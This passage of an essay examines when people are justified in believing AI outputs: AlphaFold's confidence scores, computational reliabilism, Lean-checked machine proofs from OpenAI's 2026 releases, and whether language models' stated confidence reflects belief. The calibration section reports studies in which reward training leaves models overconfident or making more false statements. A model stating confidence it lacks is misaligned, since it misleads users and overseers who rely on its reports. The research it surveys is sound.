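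Hila also considers what happens to the chain when many people rely on it. He holds that people have a duty to meet the standard of reflective justification in their own fields. A parent can reasonably leave pharmacology to others, but if pharmacists and textbook writers also got their dosages from chatbots without checking, eventually nobody in the chain might have the evidence. Duede's scientists can face that problem from the start, because they use deep learning to predict things that no one has established before.

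## Protein structures and machine-written proofs

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the residues, and DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Nobody has measured the shapes of most of these proteins, so a biologist who relies on a prediction usually can't trace it to someone who already had evidence for it.

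### What AlphaFold's confidence score estimates

AlphaFold gives each residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test). It estimates the mark that the residue would get if someone measured the protein and compared the prediction with the measurement. The marking works like this:

1. In the measured structure, find all the other residues within 15 ångströms of this one. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.)
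2. For each of these neighbours, work out how far the predicted distance is from the measured distance.
3. Find the share of distances that are wrong by less than 0.5 Å, by less than 1 Å, by less than 2 Å and by less than 4 Å, and average the four shares.

Suppose a residue has 20 neighbours, and 12, 16, 18 and 20 of them are within these limits. The shares are 60%, 80%, 90% and 100%, so the score is their average, 82.5. A pLDDT of 90 is therefore a forecast that the residue will score 90, not a 90% chance that it is right. The forecast is calibrated if residues with a pLDDT of 90 score 90 on average.

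Jumper and colleagues (2021), who developed AlphaFold, checked the score in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. They used 10,795 protein chains whose measured structures were too recent for the program to have learned from. The straight line that best fitted the results was

actual mark = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

Chains with a pLDDT of 90 had an average measured accuracy of about 88.6, which is close to perfect calibration. The correlation was 0.76, so pLDDT accounted for about 58% of the variation in measured accuracy. That is good discrimination, but individual predictions can still be much less accurate than their pLDDT suggests.

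The score is also local. If a protein has two rigid parts joined by a flexible link, AlphaFold can get the shape of each part right but the angle between them wrong, and a high score will still be accurate for nearly every residue. AlphaFold estimates this kind of error separately.

Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. Crystallographers use X-rays to map the electrons in a protein crystal, then interpret the map as a structure. The researchers compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with 102 such maps. They made the maps without using the structures on record, which are themselves interpretations.

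The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, compared with 0.86 for the structures on record. This comparison favours the structures on record, because crystallographers had fitted them to data from the same crystals. A fairer comparison is with how much a protein's shape varies from one crystal to another. Two measured structures of the same protein, from different types of crystal, typically differed by 0.6 Å, while a prediction typically differed from a measured structure by 1.0 Å.

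Many predictions matched the maps very closely, but some with very high confidence were distorted overall, had one part turned relative to another, or had misplaced side chains (the groups of atoms that stick out from the chain). The researchers estimated that about 10% of the most confident predictions had errors large enough to make the affected parts useless for designing drugs. They recommended using AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses and confirming the details by experiment.

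AlphaFold 3, which Abramson and colleagues introduced in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, drugs and other molecules. Its developers reported that it sometimes gives a definite shape to stretches of protein that have none, though usually with low confidence. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested it and three similar programs on a protein that normally binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the residues that hold the ATP in place with ones that could not. The programs still tended to put the ATP in its usual position, which suggests that their predictions relied partly on memorized complexes rather than on what would bind.

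### Believing a structure or working from it

Usefulness here is the number of weeks of laboratory work that a prediction saves. Suppose a crystallographer needs 20 weeks to determine a structure from scratch, but only 6 if she starts from a good prediction. A bad prediction costs her 2 extra weeks before her data expose it. If the chance that the prediction is good is p, it saves her on average

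14p − 2(1 − p) weeks

This is positive whenever p is above 12.5%. At 50% she saves 6 weeks on average, so she has good reason to accept the prediction as a starting point, even though she has no more reason to believe it than to doubt it.

A chemist might instead skip the measurement and design a drug around the predicted structure. If a good prediction saves her 14 weeks and a bad one wastes 60, she gains on average only when p is above 81%. Both women have the same evidence about the protein, so they should have the same credence in the prediction, but only the crystallographer can expect to save time by acting on a weak one.

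The tests support belief in some parts of a prediction more than others. A biologist is justified in believing that AlphaFold has the general shape of a region right if the region has a pLDDT above 90 and the protein resembles those in the tests. However, high-confidence predictions misplace side chains too often for her to trust the position of every one in a binding site. She should also treat the predicted angle between two regions as a hypothesis if her only evidence is a high pLDDT, because the score does not estimate how accurate that angle is.

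### Computational reliabilism

No biologist can follow all the arithmetic behind an AlphaFold prediction, but computational reliabilism, a theory Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018, does not require this. The theory holds that a belief about the result of a computer simulation is justified if it comes from a reliable computational process. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) lists the theory's original four sources of reliability: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

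In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. By his definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and its developers must have designed, coded and maintained it using a variety of "reliability indicators".

He says that reliability is a propensity and not merely a track record. A reliable algorithm is one that would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases, including those that have not yet come up. This definition suits AlphaFold, whose users mostly want to know about proteins that nobody has measured. It also allows for a good record to be misleading, because developers can raise measured accuracy by choosing favorable data and settings.

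His main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had apparently learned something from the real labels. They announced a "law of normality" for the faces of non-criminals.

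Durán uses three types of indicator to explain why this record does not justify believing the network.

Technical performance includes accuracy and error rates, how developers collect data and handle errors, and whether the program works on new kinds of data. AlphaFold's test on 10,795 protein chains falls under this heading, as does the failure of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses of radiation. Wu and Zhang's network does well on some of these indicators.

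Scientific practice concerns whether the program makes sound use of established knowledge in the relevant science. Wu and Zhang's network fails this test because it used no theory of crime, only facial measurements and labels. Durán calls this approach "just a bunch of data analysis". He contrasts it with BenevolentAI, a system that searched medical papers and data on genes, diseases and drugs, and proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Scientific practice also includes expert knowledge, which may make a program reliable in only some places. He suggests this is why IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, often disagreed with local doctors in South Korea and Denmark.

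The social construction of reliability covers debate, replication and testing by people other than the developers. After BenevolentAI proposed baricitinib, outside researchers warned that the drug could leave some patients more vulnerable to other viruses. The developers accepted limits on its use, and further laboratory tests supported their main claim. The work of Terwilliger and colleagues is an indicator of this type for AlphaFold.

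A network can meet the theory's definition of reliability without showing the theory's indicators of it. If Wu and Zhang's network would correctly classify most new faces, it is reliable by definition, whether or not it uses a theory of crime. A reliabilist can treat the lack of a theory as evidence that the network would do badly on new faces. But if the lack of a theory would count against even a network that did well on them, justification requires more than reliability.

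A simpler reason for doubt in this case is that the reliability of the network's flags depends as much on the people it is used on as on how often it classifies them correctly. About 40% of the people in the photographs were wanted or convicted. Suppose the network classified 95% of each group correctly in a population where only 1% had convictions. Of 10,000 people, it would flag 95 of the 100 with convictions and 495 of the 9,900 without, so only 16% of those it flagged would have a conviction.

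Durán also uses "true" to mean adequate for the purposes at hand, not exactly matching reality. This suits science, which often relies on approximations, but it brings justification closer to usefulness. A rough predicted structure may be adequate for a crystallographer but not for a chemist, so the same prediction could count as true for one and false for the other.

Schmidt and Blatt make two further criticisms. First, the process that produces a belief includes the person who reads the output, as when the two doctors read the same risk score of "8%" differently. The same program can therefore be part of an unreliable process for one user and a reliable one for another. Second, the theory leaves open how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They argue that the required rate should rise with the moral stakes. Someone who separates belief from action can instead say that higher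 stakes raise the credence needed to act, as they did for the chemist, but not the standard for belief.

They also point out that the theory requires people to give reasons for thinking a process reliable. That makes it a hybrid of reliabilism and internalism. Most users can't assess the indicators themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it, with access to a description of how the system works and where its developers expect it to fail.

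### Rare but serious errors

*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) sets out and tries to answer a different objection, which Paul Humphreys raised in 2020. Humphreys argues that an algorithm can be right almost all the time and still make an error so extreme that we should stop regarding the algorithm as a source of knowledge. He calls these statistically insignificant but serious errors, or SIS-errors. They are too rare to change the algorithm's success rate, so a reliabilist who looks only at that rate has no reason to react to them.

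About 37 seconds after the first Ariane 5 rocket launched, for example, its guidance software failed when converting a number into a format too small to hold it, and the rocket broke up. The engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, without adequately checking that it suited the new rocket's flight path.

Durán replies that an SIS-error shows that some reliability indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing, or else that users had bad luck. He proposes four conditions for deciding what to do next:

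- Run the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. If it doesn't, users may put it down to bad luck and keep their view of the algorithm.
- Check whether the circumstances have changed. If a face recognition program makes serious errors when people wear masks, users should suspend their trust in it for masked faces, not give it up altogether.
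- If a better indicator becomes available and undermines the old one, adopt the better one. Someone who trusted Wu and Zhang's network because of its facial measurements should give up that trust once theories of crime show that those measurements are irrelevant.
- Let the relevant community examine serious errors and, where necessary, overrule the other indicators. One woman's risk score wrongly marked her as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Nobody had thought to test for that, but a doctor could have found the mistake by checking her history.

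The first condition is weak. Most ordinary software gives the same output for the same input, so it will repeat a serious error whenever it receives the input that triggers it, however rare that input is. A rerun can detect a temporary hardware fault, but it can't show that a program is sound. No one can launch the same rocket twice, either. Durán accepts this in the Ariane case and treats it as an incorrect indicator instead.

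The other three conditions are sensible advice, but they are mostly about how to revise an opinion after something has gone wrong. They do not show that an engineer was justified in trusting the guidance software on the morning of the launch. If reliability is a propensity over an appropriate range of cases, she was not justified, because Ariane 5's flight path was outside the range in which the software had proved reliable. That answer does not need the new conditions, but it requires someone to specify the range in advance, which raises the generality problem again.

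Durán is more convincing when he says that Humphreys asks for too much. If one terrible error always destroyed justification, we could not believe any doctor or instrument with a long enough history. The seriousness of an error also matters mainly for deciding whether to act. Suppose two programs each make one error in 1,000 uses, so an output from either is equally likely to be true. Each correct answer gains one unit. If the first program's error loses one unit, the 1,000 uses bring a net gain of 998 units. If the second program's error loses 10,000, they bring a net loss of 9,001.

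Humphreys is still right that errors differ in their value as evidence. A strange mistake can reveal something about how a program works that a near miss cannot. When AlphaFold 3 places ATP in a site that can no longer hold it, a biologist learns something about all its binding predictions, including the correct ones. The reply therefore refutes the claim that a single serious error is always fatal, but it does not show that average accuracy is enough.

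### Counting the person as part of the process

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, extend computational reliabilism to human-AI teams. A person and an AI system achieve complementarity on a set of cases if they make smaller errors together than either would alone. The paper proposes that a history of complementarity should count as an indicator of technical performance, which would help a patient or regulator justify believing the team's conclusions.

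Complementarity, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. If an AI system never makes mistakes, no team can improve on it, but a team that always defers to it is perfectly reliable. If a doctor is wrong 48% of the time, a program 46% and the two together 44%, they achieve complementarity but still deserve little trust. Complementarity resembles usefulness because both compare a result with what would have happened otherwise. It also seems hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 studies in which teams often did better than people alone but, on average, did not beat the better of the person and the AI.

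### Why a checked proof does not need a reliable author

In mathematics, people and machines can divide the work so that a proof's reliability no longer depends on who wrote it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean.

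Lean is a programming language for writing proofs so explicitly that a computer can check every step. For example, a number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. To show that the sum of two even numbers, 2k and 2m, is even, a proof must include a whole number that gives their sum when doubled, such as k + m. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, then checks that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m) follows from the rules of arithmetic. The check is the same whether k + m was found by insight, by copying or by chance.

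Suppose an author attempts 4,000 proofs, and a reviewer approves 95% of the correct ones and 5% of the incorrect ones. Iizuka's formula for a person who filters a chatbot's answers then gives the share of approved proofs that are correct. The table compares this reviewer with a checker that never approves an incorrect proof.

| | 300 of 4,000 proofs correct | 1,000 of 4,000 proofs correct |
|---|---|---|
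| Correct proofs among those the reviewer approves | 61% | 86% |
| Correct proofs among those the perfect checker approves | 100% | 100% |

An author's reliability still matters a great deal when the reviewer is fallible. A perfect checker would reject every invalid proof, so a less reliable author would only have fewer proofs accepted. No real checker is perfect, since its kernel or the computer running it could have a fault. But the kernel is small enough for experts to inspect, and other people can run the proof through a separately written checker.

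A reliabilist can therefore say that a mathematician is justified in believing a checked theorem, because the check that led to her belief is highly reliable. An internalist can agree, because the mathematician can run the check herself and has good reason to trust it. The AI that wrote the proof may be as confused as Goldman's Nelson, who reached a mathematical truth by bad reasoning. That would count against the AI's belief in the theorem, if it had one, but not against the mathematician's.

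A reader also has to check that the proof is complete. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step and return to it later. When OpenAI published solutions to ten other long-open problems in August 2026, the accompanying files had no such gaps, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). An author could also assume the desired conclusion, so a careful reader has Lean list every assumption the proof uses.

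### What the formal statement means

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone defines an even number as 2k but mistakenly allows k to be a fraction. Every whole number then counts as even, including 3, which is twice 1.5. Lean will still accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, but it will also accept a proof that 3 is even. A person has to read the definitions to catch the mistake.

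This takes much less work than checking the whole proof, but it can still be difficult. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. OpenAI described this as part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a committee of five physicists initially kept the 1,147-page proof private so they could satisfy themselves it was correct.

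The committee released the Lean code in November. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, objected that the formal result is weaker than the announcement implied. The official description of the prize problem excludes a "weak" form of existence unless the solver also proves further properties, and Woit argues that OpenAI proved only the weak form. Running Lean again could not settle this objection, because it concerns what the theorem amounts to. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he adds that the committee's assessments of this result mainly checked that the Lean version matched the ordinary-language claims. That check is necessary, but it does not establish whether those claims answer the prize problem. Woit is a severe critic of the announcement, but anyone can compare the theorem with the official description.

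A Lean proof may also fail to match the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another prize problem, about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the paper's argument. Hansen still thinks the code reflects a solution, Hindustan Times reports, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check can justify a reader's belief in the theorem without justifying belief in the paper's explanation of why it is true.

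Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or who deserves credit for it. Scientific American reported that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### The manuscripts without a formal proof

More than half of the main results in October's release had no Lean proof. OpenAI called the release "raw research data" and warned that these results might contain errors. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts. One had a sign error that invalidated a central argument, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs in some and correcting an outdated citation in one.

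These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but 2.4% is not an error rate, because nobody had checked all the rest. The accounts also differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, the episode is evidence that the company checks its own work after publishing it, but not that independent readers had begun to test the collection.

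The results with Lean proofs are some evidence about the others, since they show that the model can correctly prove research-level results. But they are not a random sample. A proof with a mistake can't pass the check until someone repairs it, so the results without a Lean proof may include a disproportionate share of the mistakes. A better test would be to pick 50 of the unformalised manuscripts at random and have experts check them thoroughly. If the experts found no errors, readers could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all the unformalised manuscripts were wrong.

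Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. These failures matter partly because the share of approved proofs that are correct depends on how often the author was right before the review. In the table above, the same review process gives a share of 61% in one case and 86% in another. A reader who sees only the approved manuscripts can't tell which case applies.

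Independent checks have been slow. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He thought only seven were notable, and only one had a formal proof. OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the results, but advice on publication does not establish that the proofs are correct. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the group as having confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it had not endorsed the findings.

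Some manuscripts are also hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. When the writer asked ChatGPT about the release, it called at least one of the main results "a serious hallucination". That is weak evidence against the result, because a chatbot can reject a correct proof as well as approve a bad one. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

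By the standards of computational reliabilism, the unformalised manuscripts have some support from technical performance and very little from the wider community. Unlike an AlphaFold prediction, a written proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, which an expert can in principle evaluate, but this gives the manuscripts little advantage until someone does. OpenAI says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take about 16 working years.

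Usefulness here means the research time a result saves, minus the time spent checking it. A mathematician can benefit from an unchecked result without believing it, for example by trying the method on her own problem or by proving a theorem that begins "if this result is correct". She is entitled to believe the result once she or other experts have checked the argument, or once Lean has checked a formal version and someone competent has confirmed what that version states. Until then she should keep the "if", because a mistake spreads to any work that relies on it, as the sign error did. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that the error had spread to several manuscripts. According to Infobae, he thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

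## Whether a language model's confidence score shows what it believes

A user who can't check a chatbot's answer may look for a number that shows how confident the model is. Researchers have several ways to get this number, and they can give very different results for the same answer.

A score is useful here if it helps the user choose which answers to act on. Its usefulness is how much better she does by acting only on the answers she chose than by acting on all of them or none.

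### Three ways to get a number

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. For any piece of text, it calculates a raw score for each token that could come next, and turns these scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

Here xₖ is the raw score of token k, and T is the temperature, a setting that is typically 1 during training. A program picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

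Suppose a tester asks how much fever syrup a child of 20 kilograms needs and offers four options: (A) 10 ml, (B) 15 ml, (C) 20 ml and (D) 25 ml. She could measure the model's confidence in its answer in three ways. (The numbers are invented.)

1. She reads off the probabilities of the four letters. If their raw scores are 4, 2, 1 and 0 and the temperature is 1, then A gets 83%.
2. She shows the model the question again with "10 ml" as a proposed answer, asks whether it is true or false, and reads off the probability of "true". This is 70%.
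3. She asks how confident the model is, and it writes "95%".

The first method only compares the options with each other. If the parent has the stronger syrup, the right dose is 5 ml and every option is wrong, but the four probabilities still add up to 100%. The second method scores one answer by itself, so it also works for open-ended questions. The first is hard to use for those questions because the model may divide its probability between different ways of writing the same dose, such as "10 ml", "ten millilitres" and "two teaspoons".

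The third number is ordinary text, so any user can ask for it. But it is sampled at random like the rest of the text, and a second request might produce "90%". A tester can fix the sampling so that the model always gives the same output. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness", because the output is still a single random draw.

### What early tests found

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options across a wide range of subjects. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both became much worse, because even the largest model was biased against choosing it. Good calibration on listed options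 therefore does not show that a model can tell when they are all wrong.

The second method is called P(True). Without worked examples, the models gave most of their own answers a P(True) near 50%, and these numbers were poorly calibrated. The models did better with 20 worked examples, or when they could compare an answer with others they had produced for the same question. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall.

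Another measure, P(IK), estimates the probability that "I know" the answer before the model has proposed one. The researchers collected 30 answers to each of many trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were right, for example, the researchers added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They trained the model to predict these labels. The table shows how well P(IK) separated questions the largest model could usually answer from those it could not, measured by AUROC.

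| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing code | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School maths problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Some of this ability carried over to subjects outside the training data, but calibration often did not. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low confidence scores to nearly all the story questions. Its Brier score on them was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time.

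P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for anyone. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so P(IK) seems to contain some information about the particular model.

P(IK) can be accurate without indicating knowledge. Owain Evans gave the researchers the example of asking a model to name a composite number between 1 and 100. There are 74 of them, so a model that picks a number at random will be right 74% of the time. A P(IK) of 74% would be perfectly calibrated, even though the model is guessing.

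*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The researchers used token probabilities to measure the models' confidence. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 96%. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were right.

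### How later training changes the score

A model first learns by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text. Training penalises bad predictions using a strictly proper score, so the model does best when its probabilities match the real frequencies. Developers then train it further to give answers that people prefer or that pass a test, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards such answers. This later training does not necessarily favour accurate probabilities.

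Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human preferences seemed very poorly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem. In the syrup example, this would lower the probability of A from 83% to 51% without changing the ranking of the options.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one model, Mistral-7B. The first had only learned to predict text, the second had also learned to imitate example answers, and the third had then learned to favour the better-rated of two answers. Only the third was significantly miscalibrated, and only its last stage of training used a penalty that was not a proper score. These tests grouped answers by meaning, so "10 ml" and "two teaspoons" would count as the same. In these tests, a model could also lose its calibration if it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The proposed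 explanation is that a model is calibrated only if it can work out, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that reinforcement learning often makes calibration worse. The paper also claims that models trained to reason tend to be worse calibrated than the models they started from, and to make more false statements. Its support for this claim includes OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on the models' abilities and risks.

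Independent tests have found overconfidence in several commercial models. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) tested GPT-4o on MMLU, a common set of exam questions. The model gave its answer a token probability of 100% on 22.7% of questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. After the researchers remapped the probabilities, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.048 on every set of questions they tried.

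Remapping can also hide a useless score. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested models that label texts for social scientists. In one set of results, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.62. Three remapping methods reduced this to 0.011 or less, but adjusting the temperature reduced it only to 0.35.

These figures fit a model that was right about 15% of the time but stated a similar, high confidence every time. Changing the temperature can lower that confidence only to 50%, which would leave an ECE of 0.35, while the other methods could lower it to 15%. The Brier score after remapping was about 0.13, the same as for stating 15% every time. If this explanation is right, the remapped score was as uninformative as Forecaster A's constant 30% chance of rain.

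A model's stated probabilities can also be fairly consistent from run to run and still predict very little. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the probability that a learner would get each step of a problem right. Its estimates were too high by 33 percentage points on average, and by 47 when the researchers gave it more context. Estimates from different runs had a correlation of about 0.77 with each other, but their correlation with the learners' actual results was only 0.03, or 0.10 with the extra context. The model was predicting other people's answers, and a model might judge its own better.

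These tests show that a good result for one model, task or method is weak evidence about another. All of them used small or older models, so they do not establish how well calibrated the largest current models are.

### Rewarding calibration

Developers often train a model to reason by giving it a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model had every reason to give. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty:

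reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the confidence the model states. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.99 and a wrong one scores −0.81. At 60%, the scores are 0.84 and −0.36.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (q − p)²] = p² − (q − p)²

The part in square brackets is the penalty Brier's forecaster should expect. Whatever answer the model gives, its average reward is highest when it states q = p. That average is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

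Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model only had to minimise the Brier penalty, it could get a perfect result by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Some other proper scores have this problem even when combined with a reward for being right. With the logarithmic score, the average reward for an honest model is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19, while an absurd answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. With the Brier penalty, the 50% answer would earn 0.25 and the absurd one would still earn 0, so the model has no reason to prefer the absurd one.

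In one sense, the probability p that an answer is right can only be 0 or 1, since ten millilitres is either the right dose or not. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this but say a predictor with limited information can still be uncertain. In practice, the reward pushes the model's stated confidence q towards the share of right answers among cases the model can't tell apart.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, on 20,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, which require facts from two passages. They removed one of the passages in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on new questions of the same kind and on six other datasets.

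| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a second model judging its answers | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for right answers seems to have stated a confidence of nearly 100% every time, since its ECE equals its error rate and its AUROC is no better than chance. Suppose a user gains one unit by acting on a right answer and loses two by acting on a wrong one. If she trusted this model's confidence on HotpotQA, she would act on every answer and lose an average of 0.11 units per question. With the last model, she could expect to gain by acting only on answers with a confidence above two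 thirds.

The reward lowered ECE much more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. Asking the model in the second row to do this only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model in the last row had an ECE of only 0.09 even when told not to think about its uncertainty. But on the other six sets, even this model had an ECE of 0.21, so its confidence is not reliable on unfamiliar questions.

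Scores given under a reward of this kind are weaker evidence of belief for a language model than for a person. People paid by Brier score have a reason to report the credences they already have. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that researchers can't elicit a language model's beliefs this way, because it can't receive the money and may not care about it. Training, unlike an offer of payment, changes the model, so it may teach the model to produce suitable numbers rather than to report an opinion it already had. The second model in the third row also produced well-calibrated numbers for HotpotQA, and nobody would call those the first model's beliefs.

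A number shaped by training may still express a belief. Human forecasters also learn from their mistakes, and they have credences. Stronger evidence of belief would be that the number fits the rest of what the model does. Damani and colleagues tested this by collecting different answers to the same question and adding up the model's confidence in each. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not exceed 100%. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 100%. On other datasets they were often higher, although less so than for the model trained without the Brier penalty. The model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other, which makes it hard to interpret all of its numbers as credences.

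### Whether there is a credence to report

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence generally mean it literally. Many of them want to build honest models, which should report their own confidence accurately. These researchers recognise that calibration isn't enough for honesty, since a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person.

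Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. Credences might explain some of the models' abilities, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes, which are separate programs trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, do better than chance. Their success shows that the activity contains information about truth, but not that the model believes anything. A probe could also succeed if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth.

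Even if models do have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. Suppose a tester asks whether 10 ml is the right dose, and the model gives these invented probabilities to its next word:

- "Yes": 60%
- "Sure" and other words for yes: 15%
- "No" and its equivalents: 5%
- "Probably": 12%
- Irrelevant words: 8%

The model's credence is 60% if it is the probability of "yes", 75% if other words for yes also count, and 94% (75/80) if the tester ignores every answer that doesn't mean yes or no. But "probably" also expresses an attitude to the dose, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "probably" with a 60% chance of writing "yes". Rewording the question can change all these probabilities.

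Keeling and Street also object to relying on the confidence numbers a model states. They argue that because the model samples these numbers at random, whether it reports its credence correctly is a matter of chance. This shows only that one report can be wrong, and a noisy thermometer still provides evidence about the temperature. They accept that many reports together might indicate a credence, but they see no explanation of why the reports would cluster around the model's credence rather than, say, around the numbers people usually write.

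A model's confidence score also depends on the temperature setting. Keeling and Street suggest that the least arbitrary choice is the training temperature, typically 1, but Kadavath and colleagues had to use 2.5 to make their preference-trained models well calibrated. The setting that reveals a model's credences may therefore differ from the one that gives the best calibration. If a model really is overconfident, an accurate report of its credence will be miscalibrated, and correcting the number will make it more useful but less accurate as a report of what the model believes.

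Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model. A model's behaviour is limited, but researchers can inspect and alter everything inside it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal state that represents whether a statement is true, and set four standards it must meet.

- Accuracy: the state should be right about settled matters on which the model ought to have true beliefs.
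- Coherence: it should obey logic or the rules of probability, and should not change when someone rewords a statement.
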